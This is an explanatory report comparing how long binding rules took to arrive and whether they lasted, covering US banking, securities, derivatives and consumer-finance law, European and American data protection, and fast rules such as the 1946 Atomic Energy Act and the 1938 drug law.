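Deposit insurance repays customers when their bank fails, which gives them less reason to rush to withdraw their money from a troubled bank. According to the FDIC's *A Brief History of Deposit Insurance in the United States* (1998), six states ran such schemes before 1866, starting with New York in 1829, and eight states set up new ones after a banking panic in 1907. The farm slump of the 1920s overwhelmed the later schemes. All eight had closed by early 1930, and in the worst case depositors lost 70% of their insured money.

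Members of Congress introduced 150 bills for national deposit insurance between 1886 and 1933, including more than 30 in the Congress that followed the 1907 panic. Opponents said that well-run banks would pay for reckless ones, and the failure of state insurance schemes was good evidence for this. More than 600 banks a year failed in the 1920s, but most were small and rural, and many people thought the banking system was stronger without them.

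That view became hard to defend in late 1930, when the failures spread to the cities. The House passed an insurance bill in 1932, but the Senate adjourned without acting on it. By 4 March 1933, when Franklin Roosevelt took office, every state had declared a bank holiday, closing banks or restricting withdrawals.

Even then the law nearly failed. Roosevelt, his Treasury secretary and Carter Glass, the senator behind the main banking reform bill, all opposed deposit insurance, and the American Bankers Association called it "unsound, unscientific and dangerous". Glass gave way to public opinion. Vice President John Nance Garner interrupted an impeachment trial in the Senate so that Senator Arthur Vandenberg could propose a temporary insurance fund that would start without the year's delay the administration wanted. Roosevelt signed the Banking Act on 16 June 1933, and the insurance started on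 1 January 1934.

Nine insured banks failed in 1934, compared with more than 9,000 bank failures in the previous four years. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the deposit insurance scheme, attributed part of the drop to government loans, a better economy and the fact that the weakest banks had already closed. The bankers' association endorsed the temporary scheme in April 1934, ten months after urging Roosevelt to veto it.

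### Securities

Laws against investment fraud also started in the states. In 1910 Joseph Dolley, the Kansas banking commissioner, asked for power to examine anyone selling shares or bonds in the state. A bill reached the legislature on 6 February 1911 and the governor signed it on 10 March. The SEC Historical Society's *Wrestling with Reform* reports that Dolley then examined more than 700 applications and approved 48. Nearly half the states passed similar laws, known as "blue sky" laws, within three years, and by 1933 only Nevada had none.

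These laws had large gaps. Fraudsters could avoid them by selling by post from another state, and one state had adapted its law from a statute on patent medicines, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Chasing the Devil Around the Stump*. The Investment Bankers Association promoted a weaker model law, and securities firms challenged the stronger laws in court.

During the First World War, a federal committee reviewing new securities found widespread fraud, according to Markham (2016). Its work led to a bill in 1919 that resembled the later Securities Act. Another bill, meant to make the state laws more effective, passed the House in the 1920s but failed in the Senate.

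The 1929 crash did not quickly lead to a federal law either. The Senate authorised an inquiry only in March 1932, after President Herbert Hoover asked senators to investigate rumours that speculators were driving prices down. The inquiry made little progress until the committee hired Ferdinand Pecora, a former New York prosecutor, in January 1933, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Subcommittee on Senate Resolutions 84 and 239 (The Pecora Committee)*. Pecora subpoenaed the banks' records and questioned famous bankers in front of the press. Charles Mitchell, chairman of National City Bank, admitted selling shares to a relative at a loss to avoid income tax. He had broken no law, but he resigned soon afterwards.

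The Securities Act of May 1933 required companies to disclose certain facts about the shares and bonds they offered to the public. The Securities Exchange Act of June 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to oversee the stock market. Between the two, the Banking Act separated commercial banking from investment banking, so banks that took deposits could no longer underwrite most corporate securities. This separation is usually called Glass-Steagall, after Glass and Henry Steagall, who led the fight for deposit insurance in the House. The Senate had passed an earlier bill by Glass in January 1933, after a filibuster, but the bill died in the House. Glass introduced a stricter one after Pecora's inquiry, which, according to the encyclopedia article *Securities Regulation*, showed how bankers and brokers had cheated investors.

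### Derivatives

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the chance that a borrower will default. By the 1990s banks were arranging huge numbers of these contracts privately, or "over the counter", instead of on an exchange, so regulators could not easily see who owed what to whom. In January 1992 Gerald Corrigan, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, publicly warned bankers about the risks. In May 1994 the GAO, Congress's auditors, recommended federal regulation of all the major dealers. Several bills followed, but none passed.

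Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), made the next attempt on 7 May 1998, when she issued the CFTC's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives*. It contained only questions about what rules the market might need. That same day Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and SEC chairman Arthur Levitt announced "grave concerns", according to POGO's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*. They questioned whether the CFTC had jurisdiction and feared that the paper would cast doubt on the legality of existing contracts. The Treasury then proposed a law to stop the CFTC from acting, which Born (1998) criticised in *Testimony of Brooksley Born*.

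Two months after Born testified, Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with enormous derivatives positions, nearly collapsed, and the New York Fed organised a rescue by its creditors. Even so, Congress stopped the CFTC from issuing new derivatives rules for six months. The chairmen of the two agriculture committees, which oversaw the agency, asked a working group of senior financial officials for a study. One of them later told a U.S. Senate hearing that they had been worried partly by the near-collapse and partly by the prospect of the CFTC regulating on its own. The group recommended leaving most of these contracts unregulated, and in December 2000 Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which barred the CFTC and the SEC from regulating most of them.

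In September 2008 the government had to rescue the insurer AIG, which had sold more protection against mortgage losses than it could pay for. President Barack Obama signed Dodd-Frank on 21 July 2010, 12 years after Born's paper and 16 years after the GAO's recommendation. The law required derivatives dealers to register, report their trades and put standardised contracts through clearing houses, which pay if one side defaults.

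### Writing Dodd-Frank's rules

Many of the Act's duties could not bind anyone until regulators had written the detailed rules. American Banker's *Dodd-Frank* reported that about 30 agencies had to produce roughly 400 rules or studies. The law firm Davis Polk tracked their progress. InvestmentNews' *Missed Dodd-Frank deadlines pile up on eve of anniversary* (2011) gives the firm's projection for the end of the first year, and Davis Polk's *Dodd-Frank Two-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2012) covers the second. beSpacific's *Davis Polk* (2013) gives the third-year figures, and InvestmentNews' *Dodd-Frank Act's 5th anniversary* gives those for the fifth.

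| Time since signing | Rules required | Rules finished | Share finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | About 400 | 49 | 12% |
| 2 years | 398 | 123 | 31% |
| 3 years | 398 | 158 | 40% |
| 5 years | 390 | 247 | 63% |
| 6 years | 390 | 274 | 70% |

The first-year figure makes progress look worse than it was, because more than half of the rules and studies were not due until 2012 or later. But by July 2013, the agencies had missed 172 of the 279 deadlines that had passed. Davis Polk's *Dodd-Frank Progress Report* (2016) counted 80 rules that no agency had proposed as of July 2016, only three fewer than a year earlier. These totals give a minor disclosure rule the same weight as a major rule on bank trading.

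One derivatives rule took ten years to finish. The Act told the CFTC to limit how large a position a single trader could hold in commodities such as oil and wheat. The agency issued limits in 2011, a federal judge threw them out in 2012, and the agency finished a replacement in October 2020. Like the airbag rule, it went through both court challenges and changes of administration.

### A bureau for consumer finance

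In the summer of 2007, before the crisis peaked, the Harvard law professor Elizabeth Warren proposed a federal agency to police the safety of loans. She pointed out that lenders could sell a mortgage that gave a family a one-in-five chance of losing its home, although nobody could buy a toaster that was as likely to burn the house down. The title of her article, *Unsafe at Any Rate*, referred to Ralph Nader's book on cars.

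Dodd-Frank created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau three years after the article appeared. A strict count would start from a campaign rather than a single article. By June 2009, the Obama administration had proposed the agency and a coalition of consumer groups and unions was pressing for reform, which puts the wait at 13 months. Both counts measure the demand for a single agency, but demands for federal rules on consumer lending were much older. Senator Paul Douglas introduced a bill in 1960 to make lenders state the true cost of a loan, and Congress passed the Truth in Lending Act in 1968.

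The bureau still exists in 2026, but it does much less. The GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, published on 1 December, found that the bureau closed 83% of its ongoing examinations of companies and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases in 2025 and 2026. It has started one new case under its new priorities, whereas it previously started between 8 and 56 each year. The bureau told the GAO that it wanted to reduce the burden of regulation and respect the legal limits on its authority. Its staff fell by almost 40% between January 2025 and July 2026 through retirements and voluntary departures. Congress cut the bureau's maximum funding by almost half in July 2025.

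Judges have prevented deeper cuts. The administration first tried to dismiss up to 90% of the staff and then about two-thirds, but an appeals court blocked the second plan in June (Reuters, *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans to slash*, 2026). In July a judge put the layoffs on hold until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*, 2026). In September another judge found that the administration had acted unlawfully when it tried to halt the bureau's funding, after two others had reached similar conclusions (Berry, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*, 2026).

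### The two ways of counting

| Law | Time from the crisis | Time from organised demand |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit insurance, June 1933 | 3 years 8 months | 25 to 47 years |
| Securities Exchange Act, June 1934 | 4 years 7 months | About 15 years |
| Derivatives regulation, July 2010 | 22 months | 16 years |
| Consumer bureau, July 2010 | 22 months | 1 to 3 years |

The crisis dates used here are October 1929, when the stock market crashed, and September 2008, when Lehman failed. Deposit insurance has a range because organised demand for it could be dated from either the first bill in 1886 or the many bills that followed the 1907 panic.

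Counting from the crisis measures how fast Congress can act once it is paying attention. Counting from the first demand is more useful to a campaigner who wants to know how long a law might take, because campaigners can't choose when a crisis happens. Of the four, only the consumer bureau was quick by both measures, and Warren was lucky that the crisis came soon after she proposed it.

### What lasted

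Deposit insurance and securities disclosure are still in force more than ninety years later. Deposit insurance now covers at least $250,000 per depositor at each insured bank. The insurance fund became insolvent around 1991, after the worst banking crisis since the 1930s, and Congress repaired it instead of abolishing it.

The Glass-Steagall separation lasted 66 years. Regulators began loosening it in the 1980s, and in 1999 Congress repealed the sections that kept commercial and investment banks from belonging to the same company.

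Congress began weakening Dodd-Frank much sooner. In December 2014 it repealed most of a section that would have forced banks to move many of their derivatives out of the units that held insured deposits. In May 2018 it raised the threshold for automatic stricter supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion when it failed in March 2023. A Federal Reserve review blamed the bank's managers, its supervisors and the lighter rules that followed the 2018 law. Dodd-Frank's main requirements for derivatives have survived.

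The 1930s laws that survived probably did so because the industry came to benefit from them. Insured banks found it easier to attract deposits, and honest companies found it easier to sell shares to buyers who trusted their figures. But Glass-Steagall shut large banks out of a profitable business, which gave them a reason to keep lobbying against it. Many lenders have a similar reason to oppose the consumer bureau, while most borrowers never deal with it directly.

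### Are crisis laws bad laws?

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argues that Congress legislates badly after financial crises. She says it acts in haste and adopts proposals that advocates have ready, whether or not they address the causes of the crisis, and that the resulting law is hard to undo. She made this argument in 2005 about the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the corporate governance law that followed the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. She proposes that crisis laws expire unless Congress renews them.

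The Securities Act gives her argument some support. Landis, who had helped to write the Act, denied in *Should the Federal Securities Act of 1933 be Modified* that it was "hastily drawn". He was hardly neutral, but he could point to its sources in English company law, state laws and earlier federal bills. He conceded that the damages could exceed the harm. If a careless misstatement let a company sell a bond worth $90 for $100, and the price later fell to $30 for unrelated reasons, a buyer who sold at $30 could recover $70. Landis defended this as a deterrent, but a month after his article appeared, Congress let defendants subtract losses they could show had other causes.

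The Cato Institute's *New Deal Recovery Part 27 Deposit Insurance* argues that without the Depression Congress would have rejected deposit insurance yet again, and for good reasons. Letting banks open branches across the country was a serious alternative, because a bank with branches in many regions can survive a slump in one of them. Canada had such banks, and none of them failed in the Depression. This is a fair criticism of the choice Congress made, but it doesn't show that Congress acted in haste. The crisis changed votes far more than it changed the design of deposit insurance, which Congress had debated for nearly fifty years. Congress could also study the state schemes that had failed.

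The House passed the Emergency Banking Act in March 1933 after 40 minutes of debate, and Steagall reportedly had the only copy in the chamber. The rushed law still worked, in that banks began to reopen within days and hoarding subsided.

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, replies to Romano that reformers have few chances to pass laws except after a crash. There are many investors, each with little at stake, while the industry is always organised. A crash briefly gets the public's attention, but once that fades, the industry works to weaken the law, and an expiry date would make this easier. The campaign group Public Citizen made a similar complaint on Dodd-Frank's fifth anniversary, accusing regulators and members of Congress of continuing to "delay and dilute the law". Banking Finance Law Daily (2015) reported this along with the opposing criticism from the Competitive Enterprise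 Institute that the Act was harming "Main Street".

The evidence mostly supports Coffee on timing. The deposit insurance bills, the securities bills after the First World War and the GAO's 1994 recommendation all failed in calmer years. But a crisis was not always necessary or sufficient. Kansas and many other states passed blue sky laws without a crash, and after the near-collapse of 1998 Congress passed a law against regulation. On quality, Romano's description fits some provisions better than whole laws. Deposit insurance and securities disclosure, the two reforms that were prepared the longest, have also lasted best.

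### The five milestones for each episode

The two reforms of the 1930s passed the durability test only in January 1953, because Democrats had held the White House for twenty years until then. The consumer bureau passed it in July 2020, before the cuts of 2025. Its statute is still in force, but the bureau would fail a test that required it to keep enforcing the law at roughly its earlier rate.

| Milestone | Deposit insurance | Securities | Derivatives | Consumer finance |
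|---|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | 1809: a Rhode Island bank fails, the first American bank to do so | 1910: Dolley's warnings in Kansas | January 1992: Corrigan's speech | 1960: Douglas's bill on hidden loan costs |
| Organised demand | 1886 (first bill in Congress) or about 1908 | 1919: first federal disclosure bill | May 1994: GAO recommendation | For one agency: 2007 or June 2009 |
| First binding rule | 1829: New York's scheme | March 1911: Kansas law | July 2010: Dodd-Frank | May 1968: Truth in Lending Act |
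| Comprehensive regime | June 1933 | June 1934 | July 2010 | July 2010 |
| Durability test | January 1953 | January 1953 | July 2020 | July 2020 |

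## How long did data protection law take in Europe and the United States?

Data protection law limits what organisations may do with information about identifiable people. The German state of Hesse and the US Congress passed early laws of this kind within a month of each other in autumn 1970. The European Union had a general law by 1995. The United States still has only state laws and federal laws for single industries, 53 years after a government committee recommended a general law.

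### The first national laws

Hesse began moving public records onto computers in the 1960s, and its parliament wanted some control over how officials used them. *Privacy Law and History* (2013), from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, calls the resulting act the world's first data protection law. The act covered only the state's public bodies. Its most copied feature was an independent commissioner. According to the City of Wiesbaden, the state parliament elects the commissioner, and only the state's constitutional court can remove one. The first commissioners could investigate and criticise but not impose fines.

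Sweden passed the first national data protection law in 1973, three years after a public row over its census. The act also covered companies. Anyone who wanted to keep a computerised register of people needed a permit from a new Data Inspection Board, and keeping a register without one was a crime. The board could not keep up as computers became common, and Sweden relaxed the permit system in 1982.

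West Germany followed in 1977 and France in 1978, four years after *Le Monde* revealed a plan to link French government files. These laws, which were aimed mainly at the state, came quickly compared with those on tobacco or acid rain, probably because few companies yet made their money from personal data.

Strengthening the laws was slower. Reed Smith (2009) reports that calls to amend the German act began almost at once, but draft bills lapsed in 1986 and parliament made substantial changes only in 1990. Meanwhile, the government planned a census with more than 150 questions and meant to use the answers to update local registers of residents. Many people objected, and in December 1983 the Constitutional Court struck down parts of the census law. It ruled that the constitution gives people a right to decide how others use their data, which made it much harder for any later government to abolish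 data protection.

| Year | Instrument | Scope | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Hesse act | Public bodies in one German state | Independent commissioner with no power to fine |
| 1973 | Swedish Data Act | Public and private computer registers of people | Permits from a national board, with criminal penalties |
| 1980 | OECD guidelines | Public and private sectors in member countries | None |
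| 1981 | Council of Europe Convention 108 | Computerised personal data in countries that ratify | Each country's own law, with no regulator required at first |
| 1995 | EU Data Protection Directive | Most organisations in the EU, including their organised paper files | Independent regulator in every member state, with widely varying fines |
| 2016 | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Also foreign companies that sell to people in the EU or monitor them | Fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

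### Why Europe needed a common law

Companies could easily avoid a national law by sending their files to a country without one, so regulators began to control exports of data. In the 1970s Sweden's board stopped a local authority from sending residents' details to a firm in Britain that would make plastic health cards, because Britain had no data protection law. In 1989 the French regulator held up Fiat's plan to send records on its French staff to headquarters in Turin. Italy had no data protection law either, so Fiat had to sign a contract promising to respect French standards.

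Governments first tried agreements that left each country to write its own laws. The OECD guidelines of 1980 set out eight principles, such as collecting data only for stated purposes and letting people see and correct their records. The US government endorsed the principles but did not legislate for them (Percy, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2021, *Accountability in AI*). The Council of Europe, a human rights body with more members than the European Community, adopted a binding treaty, Convention 108. Countries that ratified it had to put similar principles into national law and generally could no longer block data transfers to one another on privacy grounds.

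The European Parliament asked for a Community-wide directive in February 1975, partly to prevent conflicting national laws. The European Commission preferred the convention and in 1981 urged member states to ratify it by the end of 1982. Many did not, and in 1990 five of the twelve member states, including Italy and Spain, still had no general data protection law.

By then the Community was trying to remove trade barriers between its members by the end of 1992. A regulator who could stop a payroll file from crossing the border was one such barrier. Since 1987, governments had been able to pass most single-market laws without unanimity. In 1990 the Commission proposed a directive that would require every member state to meet a common standard of protection and, in return, forbid any of them to block data going to another. Transfers outside the Community would generally require "adequate" protection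 in the receiving country.

Agreement on the directive took five years. Countries with strict laws feared it would lower their standards, companies objected to the cost, and Britain abstained when ministers voted. The EU adopted the directive in October 1995 and gave members three years to write it into national law, but France didn't finish until 2004.

### The GDPR and the Snowden disclosures

The directive left enforcement to national law, and the results were uneven. Britain's maximum fine was £500,000 as late as 2018, a trivial sum for Google or Facebook. In January 2012 the Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation, which would apply directly in every member state and allow fines of up to 2% of a company's worldwide turnover.

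American technology companies and the US government lobbied hard against parts of the proposal. Members of the European Parliament put forward nearly 4,000 amendments, and the committee in charge postponed its vote. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency. The documents described how the agency obtained data from companies such as Google and Facebook.

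The clearest change to the text was the return of a clause restricting companies from handing Europeans' data to foreign courts and authorities. The clause was in an early draft, but the Commission removed it before publishing its proposal. Parliament restored it after the disclosures, and a weaker version survives in Article 48 of the GDPR. Parliament also asked for fines of up to 5% of turnover, and the final law allows up to 4%. In March 2014, Parliament approved its version by 621 votes to 10, a margin that had looked very unlikely a year earlier.

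Snowden's leaks probably strengthened the GDPR more than they sped it up. National governments did not settle their position until June 2015, two years after the first leaks, and the EU adopted the law in April 2016. Companies had until May 2018 to comply. The law largely does not apply to European intelligence agencies, because national security is outside the EU's powers. In the advocacy coalition framework, the leaks are a typical external event, because they weakened one coalition's allies during a dispute that was already under way.

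### The United States starts early and stops

American politicians were discussing the same problem before Hesse acted. In July 1966 a House subcommittee held hearings on a proposal to pool federal records in a national data centre, but Congress never approved it. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of October 1970 gave people rights over credit bureaus' files on them, such as the right to dispute errors.

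The 1973 report came from an advisory committee to the federal health department, chaired by the computer scientist Willis Ware. It set out principles of "fair information practice": no secret record systems, a right to see and correct one's records, and no use of data for a new purpose without consent. The OECD guidelines later drew on these ideas. The committee wanted Congress to apply the principles to every computerised system of personal data, public or private, and to let people sue for violations. It considered and rejected a central regulator.

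Congress acted within eighteen months, helped by public anger over President Nixon's abuses of power. Senator Sam Ervin's original bill would have covered business as well as government and created a federal privacy board. After companies and the Ford administration objected, Congress limited the Privacy Act of December 1974 to federal agencies and left the question of business to a study commission. In 1977 the commission recommended separate rules for different industries.

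Congress has mostly followed that approach. It protected video rental records in 1988, a year after a newspaper printed the rental history of a Supreme Court nominee. It then passed a law in 1996 that led to health privacy rules, and laws on children's data in 1998 and data held by banks in 1999. Other data had little federal protection. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for a general law on online privacy, but Congress did not pass one.

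Europe's rule on data transfers might have pushed the United States to pass a federal law, since American companies needed European data. But in 2000 the United States and the European Union negotiated an arrangement for companies that promised to follow certain principles. European judges struck it down in 2015 and its replacement in 2020, and each time the two sides agreed on a new one. These arrangements spared American companies most of the disruption that the lack of a federal law would have caused.

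California broke the pattern in 2018 with the California Consumer Privacy Act, which lets people see and delete data that larger companies hold on them and stop its sale. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had gathered enough signatures to put a strict privacy law to a public vote. He offered to withdraw it if the legislature passed a law by the end of June. Legislators passed one in about a week, preferring a law they could amend later. By June 2026, 22 states had privacy laws, according to *US Privacy Bill Clash Over AI and Data Protection* (2026).

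### Why the federal bills keep failing

Two disputes have blocked most bills for a general federal privacy law. The first is over preemption, or whether the federal law should override state laws. Companies want a single national standard, while privacy campaigners want a federal minimum that California and other states can exceed.

The other dispute is over a private right of action, the right of ordinary people to sue a company that breaks the law. Supporters argue that public agencies cannot enforce the law alone. The FTC, for example, usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. In *To maximize consumer protection, new data privacy law must include*, Suresh (2026) argues for allowing private suits under a planned Massachusetts law. Opponents point to Illinois, whose 2008 law on fingerprints and face scans allows damages of $1,000 to $5,000 for each violation.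 At the lower rate, an employer that scanned 2,000 workers' fingerprints without proper consent would owe $2 million, even if nobody had misused the data.

Congress came closest to a compromise in 2022. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act would have overridden most state laws and let individuals sue companies in some cases. A House committee approved it by 53 votes to 2. But Speaker Nancy Pelosi of California objected that it would weaken her state's protections, and Maria Cantwell, who chaired the relevant Senate committee, thought its enforcement too weak. The bill never reached the House floor. Cantwell then helped write a successor, the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024. That bill lost the support of House Republican leaders, and the House committee cancelled its vote minutes before it was due.

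House Republicans introduced the SECURE Data Act in April 2026 without Democratic support. It would require companies to collect less data, get consent before using sensitive data and let people refuse targeted advertising (Bloomberg Government, *Data Privacy Bill to Replace State Laws Floated by House GOP*). It would also override state laws and leave enforcement to the FTC and state attorneys general, with no private right to sue (Particle.news, *House GOP Unveils SECURE Data Act to Set Single Federal Privacy Standard*). Democrats on the subcommittee strongly opposed the bill at a hearing in June, and it had no companion in the Senate (IAPP, *US SECURE Data Act faces criticism during first hearing in Congress*). Brett Guthrie, who chairs the full committee, said the country was competing with China to innovate, not with Europe to regulate.

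The bill is closer to the companies' position than the 2022 compromise was, which makes it harder to pass. The US Chamber of Commerce supports it, arguing that differing state laws burden small businesses most, the Miami Herald reported. But campaigners can keep winning in state legislatures, so they are not in the kind of "hurting stalemate" that would push them to accept a weaker federal law. Each new state law makes companies want a federal law more, but it also gives campaigners more to lose from one.

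The United States still had no general law in late 2026. By September, members of the current Congress had made 49 privacy proposals, including three for rival general laws, according to Captain Compliance's *Federal privacy legislation in 2026*. Only two narrow proposals had become law. *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) reported that experts thought a general law very unlikely that year. The government's record-keeping, the subject of the 1974 Act, is also in dispute again. On 3 December a Democratic congresswoman introduced a bill meant to hold the Trump administration to account for how it handles Americans' data (Office of Rep. April McClain Delaney, *Representative April McClain Delaney Introduces Bill to Strengthen Privacy Protections*, 2026).

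### Has the European regime lasted?

European regulators have used their new powers, though unevenly. The law firm DLA Piper counted about €5.9 billion in fines under the GDPR by January 2025. Ireland's regulator, which supervises many American technology companies because their European headquarters are in Dublin, imposed about €3.5 billion of that. The largest fine was €1.2 billion, against Facebook's owner Meta in 2023 for sending data to the United States. Companies appeal against most of the big fines, so regulators have collected much less than these totals.

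A bigger test of durability began on 19 November 2025, when the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. It contains two proposals, one to delay parts of the EU AI Act and another to amend the GDPR and other data laws (Taylor Wessing, 2025). The second would make it easier for companies to train AI on personal data, shorten some privacy notices and let organisations refuse abusive requests for access.

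The Commission's most important proposed change was to the definition of personal data. The GDPR covers data about anyone who can be identified, directly or indirectly. Under the proposal, data would not count as personal for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. For example, an advertising company that holds browsing histories under code numbers might escape the GDPR if it had no realistic way to match the codes to names. Every duty in the law depends on this definition, so narrowing it would have reduced them all. The EU's data protection supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the change would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

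National governments rejected it. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the position they agreed in October 2026 keeps the existing definition but still lets companies use some sensitive data to develop AI, with safeguards. It would also reduce the number of cookie banners. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, thinks the position would still often weaken data protection. *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page on the same German news site, reports a trade union institute's finding that the Commission's plan would weaken workers' rights over their data. Uber drivers, for instance, have used access requests to defend their rights at work. Other critics wanted the package to go further. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues that it leaves enforcement to regulators who had already stretched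 the GDPR into a "law of everything" and would read the new exemptions narrowly.

The data proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament still has to agree its position, and the campaign group noyb has analysed more than 1,000 amendments in its *Ranking*. Duball reports in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* that Michael McGrath, the commissioner in charge, hopes for a position in the first quarter of 2027, while a senior parliamentary adviser expects the talks to run past February. Final negotiations between Parliament, governments and the Commission can start only once Parliament has a position.

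The European regime therefore passes the durability test so far. The EU has no governing party in the usual sense, but the 1995 directive stayed in force after the centre-right replaced the centre-left as the largest group in Parliament in 1999, and it reached ten years in October 2005. The GDPR kept the directive's main duties and added to them. It has been in force since May 2016, and its core remains intact.

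### The five milestones

The 1995 directive counts as Europe's comprehensive regime because it covered public bodies and companies throughout the EU and required a regulator in each country. It came nearly 21 years after the European Parliament's request in 1975, and this is the main count. Starting from Parliament's more detailed request in 1979 would give 16 years, while counting from 1975 to the GDPR would give 41. The United States still has no comprehensive regime after 53 years, so it is a censored case, meaning that its final count is not yet known.

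| Milestone | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | January 1968: Council of Europe's assembly warns that new technology threatens privacy | July 1966: House hearings on computers and privacy |
| Organised demand | February 1975: European Parliament calls for a directive | July 1973: federal advisory report |
| First binding rule | October 1970: Hesse act | October 1970: Fair Credit Reporting Act |
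| Comprehensive regime | October 1995: Data Protection Directive | None by December 2026 (censored) |
| Durability test | October 2005 | Not yet applicable |

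## When have binding rules come within two years, and did they last?

The United States has gone 53 years without a general privacy law, but it passed a law on atomic energy within a year of Hiroshima. A few other rules followed a disaster just as quickly. Most of those took longer if counted from the first proposal, including the banking laws of 1933 and 2010.

In a 1984 book, the political scientist Nelson Polsby divided new policies into "acute" and "incubated" ones. According to Kirkus Reviews, an acute policy comes from people close to the responsible agency, who mostly agree and consider few alternatives, so it is soon adopted. An incubated policy starts with people further from power and goes through long research and argument. Polsby classed civilian control of atomic energy as acute and Medicare as incubated.

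The reviewer thought the scheme rather pointless, and one of the complaints affects how we count the years. Polsby called the Peace Corps incubated because he traced it to much older ideas about national service, although the government set it up soon after John F. Kennedy raised it in a campaign speech. Almost any law can be traced to older ideas in this way. A stricter test is whether anyone had formally proposed the rule before the event that prompted it.

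### Atomic energy

Before August 1945, Congress and the public did not understand what atomic weapons could do, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center's *Regulating Nuclear Technology*. President Harry Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, just under a year after the bombing of Hiroshima.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) dates serious postwar planning to July 1944, a year before the first atomic test. On 19 July 1945, three days after the test, a government advisory group called the Interim Committee discussed a draft bill that would give military officers four of the nine seats on a new commission. Atomic Archive's *Notes of the Interim Committee Meeting* (1945) record a disagreement over those seats. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who led wartime research, wanted only civilians on the commission. General Kenneth Royall, one of the drafters,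 argued that strong military representation would make Congress act sooner.

Truman backed the May-Johnson bill on atomic energy in October 1945. He withdrew his support after many Manhattan Project scientists campaigned against the bill because it kept research under military control and threatened up to ten years in prison for security violations. Senator Brien McMahon had introduced a bill for federal control about a month after Hiroshima, as the Evening Post's *Use of Atomic Energy* (1945) reported. He introduced a new one in December, and Congress passed it in July 1946. A commission of five civilians took over the atomic energy program from the Army in January 1947.

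Polsby's "acute" label fits this law's speed better than its politics, which were bitter. But the dispute was over which part of the government should be in charge. The government already had a monopoly on the technology, so no company had to give anything up.

The Act also restricted sharing atomic secrets with other countries, including Britain. Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had secretly agreed in 1944 to keep working together, but most members of Congress did not know this when they voted. Congress relaxed the restriction for Britain in 1958.

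Congress rewrote the 1946 Atomic Energy Act in 1954 to let private companies own reactors. In 1974 it abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had been both promoting nuclear power and regulating it. Civilian agencies still license reactors and oversee the production of American nuclear weapons. Civilian control therefore passes the durability test, but the government's monopoly on owning reactors lasted only eight years.

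### Circuit breakers

In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Since the crash of 1987, exchanges had used circuit breakers, rules that halt all trading when the market falls too far. These were not triggered, because the lowest threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell 9.16% at worst that day. On 10 June the SEC approved a trial of new rules for shares in the S&P 500 index. They stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five minutes.

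This took only five weeks because it didn't require a new law. The SEC already supervised the exchanges, and the exchanges proposed the change, which extended a method they had used for 22 years. In 2013 they began replacing the pauses with limits on how far a price can move from its recent average, and the SEC made these limits permanent in 2019.

The SEC's other main response took much longer. In May 2010 it proposed a single database of share orders, which would let it reconstruct a crash. The industry had to build and pay for the system, and brokers didn't start reporting to it until 2020.

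### The 1938 drug law

In September and October 1937, more than 100 people in 15 American states died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a raspberry-flavoured medicine for infections. Its maker had dissolved a useful drug in diethylene glycol, a poison. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company checked the flavour, appearance and smell but not the toxicity, and that this was legal. The FDA could seize the bottles only because "elixir" implied that the medicine contained alcohol, which it did not. President Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the first reports of deaths.

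The bill was five years old by then. Cavers, a law professor who had helped draft it, calls its history "a campaign of attrition" in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. Nearly every member of the House had affected businesses in his district, and most newspapers ignored the bill because they feared losing advertising. The Federal Trade Commission lobbied to keep its authority over advertisements, and in June 1936 the House killed the bill over that issue by 190 votes to 70. Even after the deaths, apple growers kept fighting to let judges overrule the government's experts on how much insecticide could remain on fruit.

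Most of the Act had been in development since 1933, but its best-known clause was added quickly after the elixir deaths. That clause required companies to satisfy the government that a new drug was safe before they sold it. The drafters in 1933 had kept the existing system, in which the FDA acted only after a violation, and Cavers thought a broad licensing system would have been politically impossible. He also thought the elixir might have killed people even if an earlier version of the bill had passed. Senator Royal Copeland introduced the new rule as a separate bill before the end of 1937, and Congress added a fuller House version to the main bill.

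*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), a study of this Act, describes the common view that a tragedy provokes public outrage, which pushes politicians to regulate. Cavers's account only partly fits this view. Five months after the Act passed, consumer organisations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to the bill. The deaths probably did more to change what members of Congress would accept than to create a public campaign for this law.

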